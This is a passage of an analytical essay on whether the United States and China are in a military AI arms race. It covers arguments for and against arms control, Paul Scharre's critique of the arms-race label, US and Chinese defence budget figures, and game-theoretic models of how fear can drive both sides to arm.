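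How Chinese forces would fight such a war is less settled. The plan launches projects to modernise "military theory", the body of ideas that guides Chinese military practice. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, takes this as a sign that leaders are unhappy with current theory, and he expects operational concepts and doctrine to change over the next few years. Rules on this work, in force since March 1, include ways to measure how much a theory adds to combat effectiveness.

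The plan aims to give the military better channels for adopting civilian advances and to make all major infrastructure meet defence requirements, which is what Kot's argument would lead a wary American to fear. Tang's account of progress so far is less alarming. In 2019 the military's own newspaper complained that civilian participation was slow in some regions and had stalled in others, and in 2025 officials were still trying to simplify the paperwork for companies. American fears that China has seamlessly joined its civilian and military sectors therefore go beyond the facts, although a planner preparing for 2030 would probably care more about the aim than the delays.

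By Kot's reasoning, Hegseth's strategy gives Beijing equal cause for suspicion. If the US armed forces can use every leading American model for any lawful purpose a month after its release, Chinese analysts have little reason to regard any of them as civilian.

### The case against arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think that arms control treats AI as something it is not. Treaties of the usual kind count weapons and cap their number. AI power comes from computing time, engineers, electricity and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. An inspector who visited in the morning might find a model drafting legal documents, and by noon the same model could be writing fraudulent emails, with nothing in the building changed. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of their article, from a conversation with one of them.)

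Their second objection is that only the United States would comply with a treaty. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce it on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese organisations ignored it. They compare this with German behaviour under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behaviour during the Cold War. China would also gain from any general slowdown because it is behind in chips and leading models. International schemes can also spread the technology they are meant to contain. President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal offered nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

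They want the United States to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the chips, chipmaking machines, cloud computing, software and talent needed for AI. They cite estimates that control of these chokepoints could last five to ten years. They also want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can during that time.

Some of this is persuasive, particularly the point about inspecting software. The evidence that China would cheat is weaker. Their examples of states breaking arms treaties are Germany, the Soviet Union and Russia, while their evidence about China concerns trade agreements, hacking and the copying of American models.

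Their proposed blockade is also in tension with their claim that nobody could enforce an agreement. They support that claim by pointing out how badly the existing controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services. But a blockade needs good chip tracking as much as a treaty does. If Washington can track chips closely enough to keep them from China for a decade, it could perhaps track them closely enough to verify a mutual limit.

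Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states have still managed to limit some of it. They argue that dual use makes agreements difficult because it affects the information states need to design them. This more careful claim leaves room for some agreements on AI but not others, whereas Dodge and Hochberg rule out any that would really bind.

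### Would winning make anyone safer?

Writing for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, Peter Quaranto responded to the January strategy. He agrees that the great powers are racing but doubts that the race would make either more secure. He argues that a winner-takes-all contest would be expensive and could make later wars and disasters more likely. Even governments that reject a treaty on autonomous weapons have an interest in avoiding unintended escalation, so he suggests that they begin with voluntary safeguards, alone or in pairs.

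Someone who holds the structural view could accept much of this. States that distrust each other can still want to avoid an accident, and a safeguard that stops a country's own machines from firing by mistake is worth having even if the rival cheats. Quaranto offers less on agreements that a state might gain by breaking, such as a limit on how capable military AI can become.

Ferguson makes a more direct challenge, because he accepts that the rivalry is real and still wants AI arms control. He compares the American lead in AI to the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He argues that the lead is valuable but temporary, and that the danger grows as America gets closer to winning. In his view, China has reason to fear a crippling cyberattack while the lead lasts, so Xi might decide to act first. Xi could, for example, claim the right to collect customs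 duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist, which could eventually give Beijing control of the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

Ferguson also thinks the Iran war showed how little a technological lead can decide. American forces hit a great many targets very fast, but used up an alarming share of some munitions doing it. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones. When he wrote in June 2026, the United States had not found an acceptable way to reopen it by force.

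Dodge and Hochberg think China wants arms control because it is in a weaker position, and that America should therefore refuse. Ferguson thinks this weakness means China needs an agreement now, and that America should take advantage of that. His forecast depends on a guess about Xi's thinking, which he describes as both paranoid and rational. He offers no direct evidence that Beijing is planning the move he forecasts, but even a modest chance of it would support his argument, given the damage a war over Taiwan would do.

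An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion about AGI, accepting nearly all of the realists' structural logic but using it to argue against going faster. It argues that if the first state to build AGI gains lasting supremacy, rivals will race even when they know the technology is unsafe, because a catastrophe would hit everyone whoever won, while only the winner would gain supremacy. The article calls these conditions the "suicide region", where more chips and bigger models bring disaster sooner without creating stability. Because trust won't solve the problem, states would have to change the game itself.

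### Evidence that would count against the view

This view is easy to make unfalsifiable. Its supporters can say that two states' interests clashed if they arm and overlapped if they hold back. To make the view testable, they have to say in advance what those interests and each state's capabilities are, and what each government will do as a result.

The strongest evidence against this view would be a military AI programme that changed after expectations changed, while the dispute over Taiwan, the technology and the balance of forces stayed the same. The different chip policies of the Biden and Trump administrations come close, but business lobbying makes that comparison hard to interpret. Records of what officials believed when they approved particular weapons would be better evidence. So would a case of successful reassurance, in which one country visibly delayed a weapon it could build and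 its rival also slowed down, even though their quarrel was unresolved.

Kot proposes testing his idea by comparing two periods in which Washington was equally hostile to China but found Chinese civilian and military technology easier to tell apart in one than in the other. If export controls were looser when the technologies were easier to tell apart, that would show that distinguishability matters independently of hostility. If the controls were the same, hostility would be enough to explain them. He warns that history may not contain two such periods.

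Evidence that domestic interests shape the programmes would also weaken the view. Tang thinks that some of the new language on military-civil fusion in China's plan came from local governments and companies rather than from senior officers. If so, part of what looks like a response to America may be an attempt to win defence business. Kot suggests that America and China might race to develop AI even if they had no military quarrel, noting that the United States and Japan competed economically and technologically in the 1980s while they were close military allies.

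## The view that there is no AI arms race in the strict sense

Some analysts accept that the United States and China are competing over military AI but think "arms race" is the wrong term, and that governments misled by it will make bad decisions. The best known is Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. His 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, begins by stating that there is no such race, then mostly discusses the dangers he thinks people should fear instead.

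### Scharre's tests

Scharre argues that the United States and China do not meet Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. He thinks they are arguably evenly matched rivals, as the definition requires, but their military spending is not growing by more than 10 percent a year in both countries at once, which it also requires. The best figure Scharre could find for American spending on AI came from Bloomberg Government, which identified $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of a total of more than $700 billion.

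Scharre looked at the share of the military budget that went to AI, whereas Wallace looked at how fast a country's whole military budget was growing. A small share can still be growing very quickly. The 0.7 percent figure is good evidence that AI was not straining the American budget in 2020, but it doesn't show whether the Pentagon was buying AI faster because of China.

Scharre thinks countries may instead be racing to adopt AI across their whole economies, since it is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. He compares this to the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 percent in Russia. China's share of the world's manufactured goods fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900, when Europe's share was 62 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.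 If AI works the same way, the countries that gain the most military power from it may be the ones that use it best in factories and hospitals.

Scharre says that counting private investment in AI would raise the totals but weaken the case that there is an *arms* race, because little of the money goes into weapons. That was a fair point in 2021, but it is less convincing now that Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 gives the armed forces a month to put new commercial models to use. If a civilian product can become a military one that fast, private investment adds to a country's military strength without appearing in its defence budget, and a test based on defence spending could miss a race.

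Scharre is willing to use the term "arms race" in one sense, which comes from biology. Biologists use it when predators and prey evolve to outdo each other, for instance by running faster, and neither ends up better off. Armies that automate to keep pace with each other would fit that description, even if neither spent abnormal amounts.

### Cutting corners on testing

Scharre worries most that armies will field AI before testing it properly because they think a rival is about to field it first. He made the same argument in an article published by CNAS (2019), saying that the belief in a race was more dangerous to each country than falling behind.

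Armed forces already tolerate a lot of accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the services. New technology adds to the risk because nobody knows how often it will fail until someone tests it, and machine learning can fail in ways that older testing methods were not designed to catch. In a 2019 assessment requested by Congress, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the Pentagon's methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring that it was safe and worked properly.

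Scharre's main example of a shortcut is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers had planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called a vortex ring state, but they were behind schedule and ran only 33. In April 2000 an Osprey entered that state and crashed, killing 19 people. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had been "more important than making sure we'd done all the testing we could". Slow bureaucracy does not prevent shortcuts, since the F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

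These examples show that the American military cuts corners when it is in a hurry, but not that fear of a foreign rival causes the hurry, since the Osprey's managers were worried about a budget. Scharre infers that a rival would have a similar effect, which seems reasonable, and Hegseth's demand for speed is the sort of order Scharre was warning about. But Scharre also points out that the military has reasons not to cut corners, since commanders want weapons they can trust and armies often insist on sturdier equipment than civilians do.

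He has since extended the worry to China. In December 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Chinese military might take more risks in testing because it feels behind, and that a drone might enter service despite a high failure rate if Xi Jinping ordered it. Chinese officers' doubts about their army's readiness would presumably add to that feeling. He is sceptical of the common claim in Washington that China will automate more readily because an authoritarian government doesn't trust its people. The Chinese officers he has met mostly want humans to keep supervising the machines.

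A badly tested weapon could kill friendly forces. Automated air defences have already done so, as American Patriot missile batteries did in 2003. Scharre can imagine an autonomous boat colliding with another vessel near Taiwan and setting off a political crisis. He doubts this would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse, though he thinks some might feel they had to respond to look strong.

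### Races that turned out to be imaginary

Heather Roff, then a researcher at Cambridge, objected to the term two years before Scharre's article, which cites her. According to Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, she argued that competition in research and technology across whole economies "is not really an arms race". She also made a stronger claim than Scharre's, that describing this competition in military terms could lead governments to adopt policies that intensified their rivalry and made conflict more likely.

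Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyber conflict who wrote for the same issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, agreed that AI had not started a new arms race. But she thought it was speeding up an older competition between China and the United States, perhaps exponentially, and that people worried about an arms race should worry more about what China's rise would do to the global order.

In their 2022 essay for the *Bulletin*, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl give two main examples of what happened when Americans wrongly believed they were in a race. In the late 1950s, many American experts thought the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pushed the United States to build its own as fast as it could. A secret intelligence estimate in 1961 found that the Soviets had four, at a time when the Americans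 had about forty. During the Second World War, scientists such as Leo Szilard urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme.

Belfield and Ruhl argue that in both cases the effort produced weapons sooner than necessary. They borrow Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that doesn't suit a country's real situation. They expect this to be especially likely with AI because, as the engineer Missy Cummings has pointed out, progress in AI is easy to fake. A government could stage an impressive demonstration of a system that doesn't work, and its rivals could spend heavily trying to copy it.

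They also concede that the scientists of 1942 were right to go ahead, given how little they knew about the German programme. A government can therefore make a reasonable decision and still end up in an unnecessary race. To avoid this, it needs better intelligence about its rival, which is hard to get when the technology is software.

### What the budgets look like now

Scharre repeated his argument on the podcast in December 2025, saying the competition was "clearly not an arms race" by academic standards. He put AI's share of the American defence budget at about 1 percent and said that, whatever Pentagon leaders claimed, their real top priority was the F-35. He preferred the term "adoption competition". He estimated that the American military was five to ten years behind the best commercial AI, so it hardly mattered whether American laboratories were six or twelve months ahead of Chinese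 ones.

Four months later the Pentagon asked for far more money. The figures below count different things, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

| US budget year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, estimate | AI-related research and development | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026, request | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion | 1.4% |
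| 2027, request | Drones, defences against drones, AI computing and other AI | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |
| 2027, Senate draft | Drones and defences against drones only | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

The 2026 figure comes from the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025). It includes remotely piloted aircraft but leaves out AI inside other weapons. At the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a reporter asked for the total AI request. A senior official answered with the $13.4 billion for autonomy, and a Navy official added that AI ran through many of the Navy's weapon systems. Even the autonomy money is hard to trace, because it is spread across 348 budget lines (Sherman, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, 2025).

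The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for AI computing, including government-owned data centres and portable computing units for troops in the field. A further $53.6 billion would go to the Drone Dominance programme, but only $16.9 billion of that is for buying unmanned systems and encouraging companies to make more. Another $14.4 billion is for defending against drones, and $13.5 billion is for a supply network to support autonomous forces. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gives a total of $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. This is the closest match to the previous year's $13.4 billion, and is about four times as much.

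The Defense Autonomous Working Group, a small office that tests drones with American commandos, had $225.9 million in 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

Congress may provide far less than this. The Pentagon put the whole $102.5 billion into a separate $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of that size was "not going to happen". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, compared with $14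 billion for the F-35. If the Senate's version became law, Scharre's jibe about the Pentagon's real priority would still be fair.

Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for drones in October, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying in June that the department might give up some of its most sophisticated weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if the reconciliation package failed. That would move AI up the Pentagon's priorities without increasing its budget, so Wallace's test would not detect it.

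### China's spending

Estimates for China are older and rougher. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies published in 2020. It found that about 1.9 percent of the military's public contracts between April and November of that year involved AI or autonomy. From these it estimated that the Chinese military probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This figure is a minimum because it excludes secret contracts. CSET judged it roughly equal to American spending, although Bloomberg Government's estimate for the United States in the same year was three times as high. Such estimates depend heavily on what is counted.

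*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Many had short deadlines, and the researchers described the result as "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation", according to the news site Hvylya. If they are right, China could be moving quickly without spending much, and its budget would be a poor guide to how hard it is competing.

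The figures for China's total military spending are better. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts it at $86 billion in 2006 and $335 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation, an increase of just over 7 percent a year. The official budget also grew by an average of 7 percent a year from 2015 to 2025, and never by more than 9.2 percent, according to the Lowy Institute. It grew faster, by 12.7 percent a year, between 2001 and 2014, before most of the talk about an AI arms race.

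Beijing certainly spends more on its military than it admits. The Pentagon said in 2025 that the true figure might be 32 to 63 percent above the official one, and FDD (2026), an American think tank, notes that falling prices in China mean each yuan buys more. But hidden spending raises the growth rate of China's military spending only if the hidden part is growing faster than the official part.

### Do the two countries still fail the test?

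Spending figures still support the view that there is no AI arms race in the strict sense, though less clearly than in 2021. By Wallace's measure, which uses the whole military budget, the United States may now qualify as being in an arms race. The Pentagon described its 2026 request as 13.4 percent above the previous year's budget, and Bloomberg Government calculated that the 2027 request was 42 percent above the 2026 one. Even the Senate's draft, at nearly $1.1 trillion, would be up to 14 percent above the 2026 request, which is probably still around Wallace's 10 percent threshold after inflation.

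China's budget shows no matching jump, and Wallace requires both countries to speed up their spending at once because of their rivalry. Some of the new American money has little to do with China or AI. Rogers said that any smaller package would have to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had caused in the defence budget, and the Pentagon's $350 billion request includes $30 billion to repair barracks and other run-down buildings. But AI and autonomy were the second-largest part of the request. If Congress paid for them and China's spending then rose by more than 10 percent a year in response, it would be hard to keep denying that there was a race.

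### Agreeing about words, disagreeing about the race

Scharre agrees with critics such as Verity Harding that governments should stop claiming to be in an AI arms race. He thinks the claim encourages other countries to skimp on testing. He disagrees with those who think such claims are already causing a race, because he thinks the race has not begun. The harm he fears does not depend on how a rival reacts, since an army that rushes out an unreliable weapon endangers itself even if the other side was never racing.

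His advice is correspondingly modest. He wants the United States to keep adopting military AI, pay for much better testing, and be open enough about that testing to reassure others. Someone who thinks the build-up itself makes war more likely would find this insufficient.

Denying that there is an AI arms race doesn't always ease tensions. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a Pentagon under secretary, said while arguing for more spending that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it".

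Scharre's figures also support the self-fulfilling account, which requires that the belief in a race was false when people first held it. Officials were warning of a race when AI took up less than 1 percent of the American defence budget, and the request for $102.5 billion came several years later. This order of events fits a self-fulfilling prophecy, but also other explanations. The Pentagon says it is buying drones in bulk because of lessons from recent conflicts, which it could have learned without believing in a race with China.

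## Can fear alone make two states arm?

The three views differ on what the United States or China would do if it were sure that the other would not build AI weapons. People who think expectations drive the rivalry assume that it would hold back too, while those who think rivalry drives military AI whatever anyone expects assume that it would build them anyway. Game theory can't establish which assumption is right, but it shows how much depends on this. It also shows that two governments can be certain to arm even when both would almost certainly prefer that neither did.

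### Spirals and deterrence

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave this disagreement its usual form in a 1976 book and restated it briefly in *War and Misperception* (1988). In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and the threats confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, one state really is aggressive and underestimates how willing the others are to fight, sometimes because it takes their offers of compromise as a sign of weakness. Jervis also calls these the World War I and World War II models, although he thinks neither war fits its model well. Hitler, for example, would have gone to war even if he had understood his opponents perfectly.

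The two models call for opposite policies, because threats make a frightened rival more dangerous and concessions encourage an aggressive one. Jervis argues that people who argue over the models mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions, since anyone can accept that some states are frightened and others aggressive.

The behavior of two states doesn't settle which model applies. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s, until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis thinks the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, though the pattern looks like a spiral. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan succeed. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, adds that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear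 of loss, so scholars have to look for the motive in the archives, which are still closed for military AI.

Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know that their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that their rivals know it too. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene, because it understood that the United States was no threat. China did intervene, and American leaders attributed this to China's unremitting hostility. Richard Perle, who later became an assistant secretary of defense, argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, it would need the weapons, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted money. Perle left out the possibility that a peaceful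 Soviet Union would feel threatened and arm in response.

### A stag hunt in numbers

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) applies the story to disarmament, where each state's first choice is that nobody arms and its last is to be unarmed while its rival is armed.

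Suppose that two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new AI weapon, and that each values the outcomes as follows.

| | Rival refrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be one government's estimate of the chance that the other will arm. Refraining is worth 4 if the rival refrains and nothing if it arms, so on average it is worth 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 4*p*. Arming is worth an average of 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Arming is therefore better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, or when *p* is above one third. A government that sees a 20 percent chance of its rival arming gets 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from arming, so it holds back. At 50 percent, it gets 2 from restraint and 2.5 from arming, so it arms.

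Here a forecast can be self-fulfilling. Both governments arm if each puts the chance that the other will arm above one third, and both refrain if each puts it below. Either outcome confirms the expectations that led to it, even though the governments' interests and technology are the same in both cases.

If the value of arming alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other values stay the same, arming has an expected value of 5 − 3*p*, while refraining still has one of 4 − 4*p*. The difference is 1 + *p*, which is positive for any *p*. Both governments therefore arm and get 2 each, though they could have had 4 each if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and expectations no longer affect the choice, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint would arm to take advantage of it.

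A state can value arming alone at 5 out of fear as well as greed. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion if they could be made safe, but neither can offer anything that would make the other feel safe. For example, if each feels secure only with the larger army, they cannot both be satisfied. Scott Bessent's insistence on keeping the American lead sounds a little like this. If China feels the same way about its own position, fear alone can make both countries arm, and reassurance won't stop them.

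A mistaken belief about the technology could have the same effect. Many who want the United States to race China expect the winner to dominate the world. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz doubts that such dominance is achievable in practice. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. It has no comparable superiority over China. If he is right, being the only side to arm is worth less than supporters of a race think. Two governments could then be in a stag hunt but arm because they believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

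### What it costs to be caught unarmed

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the first game, for example, if a state caught unarmed could recover fairly well, refraining alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. The government would then arm only if it thought the chance of its rival arming was above one half, rather than one third, because wrongly trusting its rival would do it less harm.

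This was part of the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two sides could therefore have disagreed about the bomb even if they had agreed about Soviet intentions.

Jervis gives another example from 1970s Rhodesia, where a proposed scheme would have guaranteed white residents a fair payment for their property if they left. He expected this guarantee to make them more likely to stay, since they would no longer have to rush out ahead of their neighbours. Deposit insurance worked similarly in Merton's account of bank runs. For military AI, the equivalent would be anything that let a country survive a surprise from a rival's software, such as forces and communications that did not all fail at once.

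Governments may also overlook the outcome they would like best. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, covered the cases in which only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did. On that basis it favoured building. Jervis points out that it left out the case in which neither did. In the stag hunt above, a planner who overlooked the box worth 4 would always conclude that arming was best.

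### Schelling's burglar

The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling studied a more sudden danger in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In his example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the man is about to shoot, and the man may suspect that the burglar thinks so, so each has a reason to fire first. Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other if both people calculated rationally.

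Fear alone can't make two states arm if each knows how likely the other is to attack irrationally. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) gives an example in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking irrationally. A rational player attacks in self-defence only if the chance that the other will attack is above one half. When the chance of an irrational attack is 20 percent on both sides, neither wants to strike first, and each can work out that the other doesn't either, so neither has anything to fear beyond that 20 percent. When it is 80 percent, both attack. Adding more layers of suspicion ("he thinks that I think") makes no difference in either case.

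Schelling did find ways for fear to compound. One is nervousness. A frightened man facing an armed burglar is more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar and makes him more likely to shoot too. Fear can also compound in a group that decides by vote, because greater danger persuades more members to vote for an attack.

The case he developed furthest was an imperfect warning system. Operators who demand strong evidence before treating a dot on the screen as a bomber risk missing a real one, while those who accept weak evidence risk launching an attack because of a seagull. When the danger of attack rises, it is rational to accept weaker evidence. This makes a mistaken attack more likely, and the other side, having to allow for that, may accept weaker evidence too. Anyone setting up an autonomous air defence system faces the same choice about how readily it should fire.

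Schelling also showed that a country may gain by making itself less able to surprise its enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

### How fear can spread without nerves or false alarms

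Governments vary more gradually than Schelling's burglar, who was either irrational or entirely reasonable. Some would arm under any circumstances, some are tempted to, and some would arm only if they were almost sure that a rival was arming. A government that doesn't know which kind it faces has to consider all of them, which is enough for fear to spread.

In this version of the stag hunt, the value of arming alone differs between governments. It is spread evenly from 3 to about 4.11 across the governments a country might face, and each government knows its own value but not its rival's. The other payoffs stay at 4, 2 and 0. Ten percent of the possible governments value arming alone above 4, so they arm whatever they expect their rival to do. The remaining 90 percent would all prefer that neither side armed.

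If a government values arming alone at *x*, it should arm when *x*(1 − *p*) + 2*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or equivalently when *x* > 4 − 2*p*/(1 − *p*). This threshold falls as *p* rises, so arming becomes the better choice for more governments.

| Chance that the rival arms | Arming is best if arming alone is worth more than | Share of governments that arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 3.78 | 30% |
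| 30% | 3.14 | 87% |
| 87% | any value in the range | 100% |

A government with a value of 3.9 initially prefers restraint, but it knows that at least 10 percent of possible rivals will arm, and that risk is too high for it. Once governments like this one are expected to arm, the chance that a rival will arm is 30 percent, which is too high for a government with a value of 3.2. In the end, even the mildest government arms because it correctly expects every other government to do so.

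The aggressive minority can be much smaller. If the values run evenly from 3 to 4.01, about 1 percent of governments would arm unconditionally. The share that arms then rises to 3, 7, 16 and 39 percent, and at the next step every government arms.

Fear does not spread if 10 percent of governments still arm unconditionally but the other 90 percent all value arming alone at exactly 3. As in the first stag hunt, these governments arm only if they see more than a one-third chance of facing an armed rival. They see a 10 percent chance, so they refrain. Their lower willingness to arm does not alone explain this. They would also refrain if they all valued arming alone at 3.5, the average for the same 90 percent in the earlier case, because they would then arm only if they saw a chance above 20 percent. Fear spread in the earlier case because there was always another government only slightly less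 willing to arm than the last one.

Whether pessimistic forecasts can be blamed for an arms race therefore depends on how these values are distributed. If 90 percent of governments are at 3, a general belief that rivals will arm would still cause a race, while a general belief in restraint would mostly prevent one. If the values are spread evenly, a race follows whatever people believed at first, because governments can reason their way to the same fear without hearing an alarming speech. A reassuring speech would help only if it contained information about the rival they faced.

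### A race that almost nobody wants

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, two governments choose once, at the same moment, whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get zero. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses *d*. One that builds bears a cost, *c*, and gains a small advantage, *μ*, if its rival has not built. Besides money, the cost includes whatever else the leader would have liked to do with the resources. It is lower for a leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons or whose supporters profit from them.

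Each government knows only its own cost of arming, which is independent of its rival's. Every possible cost is below *d*, so any government would rather arm than be the only one unarmed. A government whose cost is below *μ* will arm whatever its rival does. The rest prefer mutual restraint, and they are nearly all governments if *μ* is tiny.

Whether fear spreads depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of possible governments whose cost is *c* or lower. If a government with cost *c* expects every government with a lower cost to build, its expected loss from staying unarmed is *F*(*c*)*d*, while its cost of building is *c*. When the condition holds for every possible cost, each government in turn finds that building is better, and the small gain *μ* breaks any tie.

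For example, suppose the loss from being caught unarmed is 10, and the cost of building is spread evenly from 0 to 9 across possible governments. A government with a cost of 4.5 expects the half of its possible rivals with lower costs to build. Its average loss from staying unarmed would then be 5, which is more than 4.5, so it builds. The same reasoning works at every other cost in the range. Baliga and Sjöström prove that in such cases both governments always build in the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of policies from which neither side would want to depart. This remains true however rare unconditionally aggressive governments are, as long as some exist.

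Jervis wrote in 1978 that spirals happen partly because the people in them don't understand what is going on. Notes on MIT OpenCourseWare similarly use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fueled by misperception, and treat tragic spirals from security competition separately. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, everyone understands the situation and the race still happens, so explaining the security dilemma to generals would not be enough to get them out of it.

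The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for the United States and China. The first is that each government is very unsure of its rival's costs. If its estimate is fairly precise, the multiplier condition fails and restraint becomes possible again. The two countries have studied each other for decades, which might have made their estimates precise enough, but a new leader or a new technology could make them uncertain again.

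The second assumption is that neither government knows the other's preferences. If one government's preferences became public knowledge, the fear could not spread even if the other's stayed secret, except in the rare case where the first government turned out to be aggressive or close to it. So a country could help stop the fear from spreading by making its own intentions clear without waiting for its rival to do the same, though convincing others would be difficult.

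### When talk is enough

Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can prevent the race, even though every government has a reason to sound peaceful: it wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself. The obvious arrangement, in which tough governments admit to being tough and the others say they are peaceful, doesn't prevent the race, but a less obvious one can.

Before deciding whether to build, each government announces that it is a dove or a hawk. This announcement is not binding. Nearly all governments are "normal", with fairly high costs of arming, and they say "dove" and mean it. A few are "very tough", including those that would build in any case, and they also say "dove", because that gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. Some governments between these two groups are "fairly tough" and say "hawk". They will hold back if their rival does, but are very reluctant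 to take the risk.

If both governments say "hawk", neither builds, because saying it shows that a government is willing to hold back. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build. If both say "dove", normal governments stay unarmed and very tough ones build.

A fairly tough government says "hawk" because it cares most about knowing what its rival will do. It ends up in a race with almost everyone, but it is never unarmed when its rival arms. Its honesty also helps the others, because a normal government that hears "dove" then knows that its rival is either normal or one of the very rare very tough ones. Fear would have spread through the fairly tough governments, but they are missing from the group that says "dove", much as they were in the example where 90 percent sat at 3. When aggressive governments are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of a race from certainty to almost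 zero.

Baliga and Sjöström show that in any arrangement where talk prevents some arms races, an aggressive government will sometimes arm against a normal, peaceful one that trusted it. They compare this with the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's without intending to keep to the limit. They think both sides may have been sincere about the test ban treaty of 1963.

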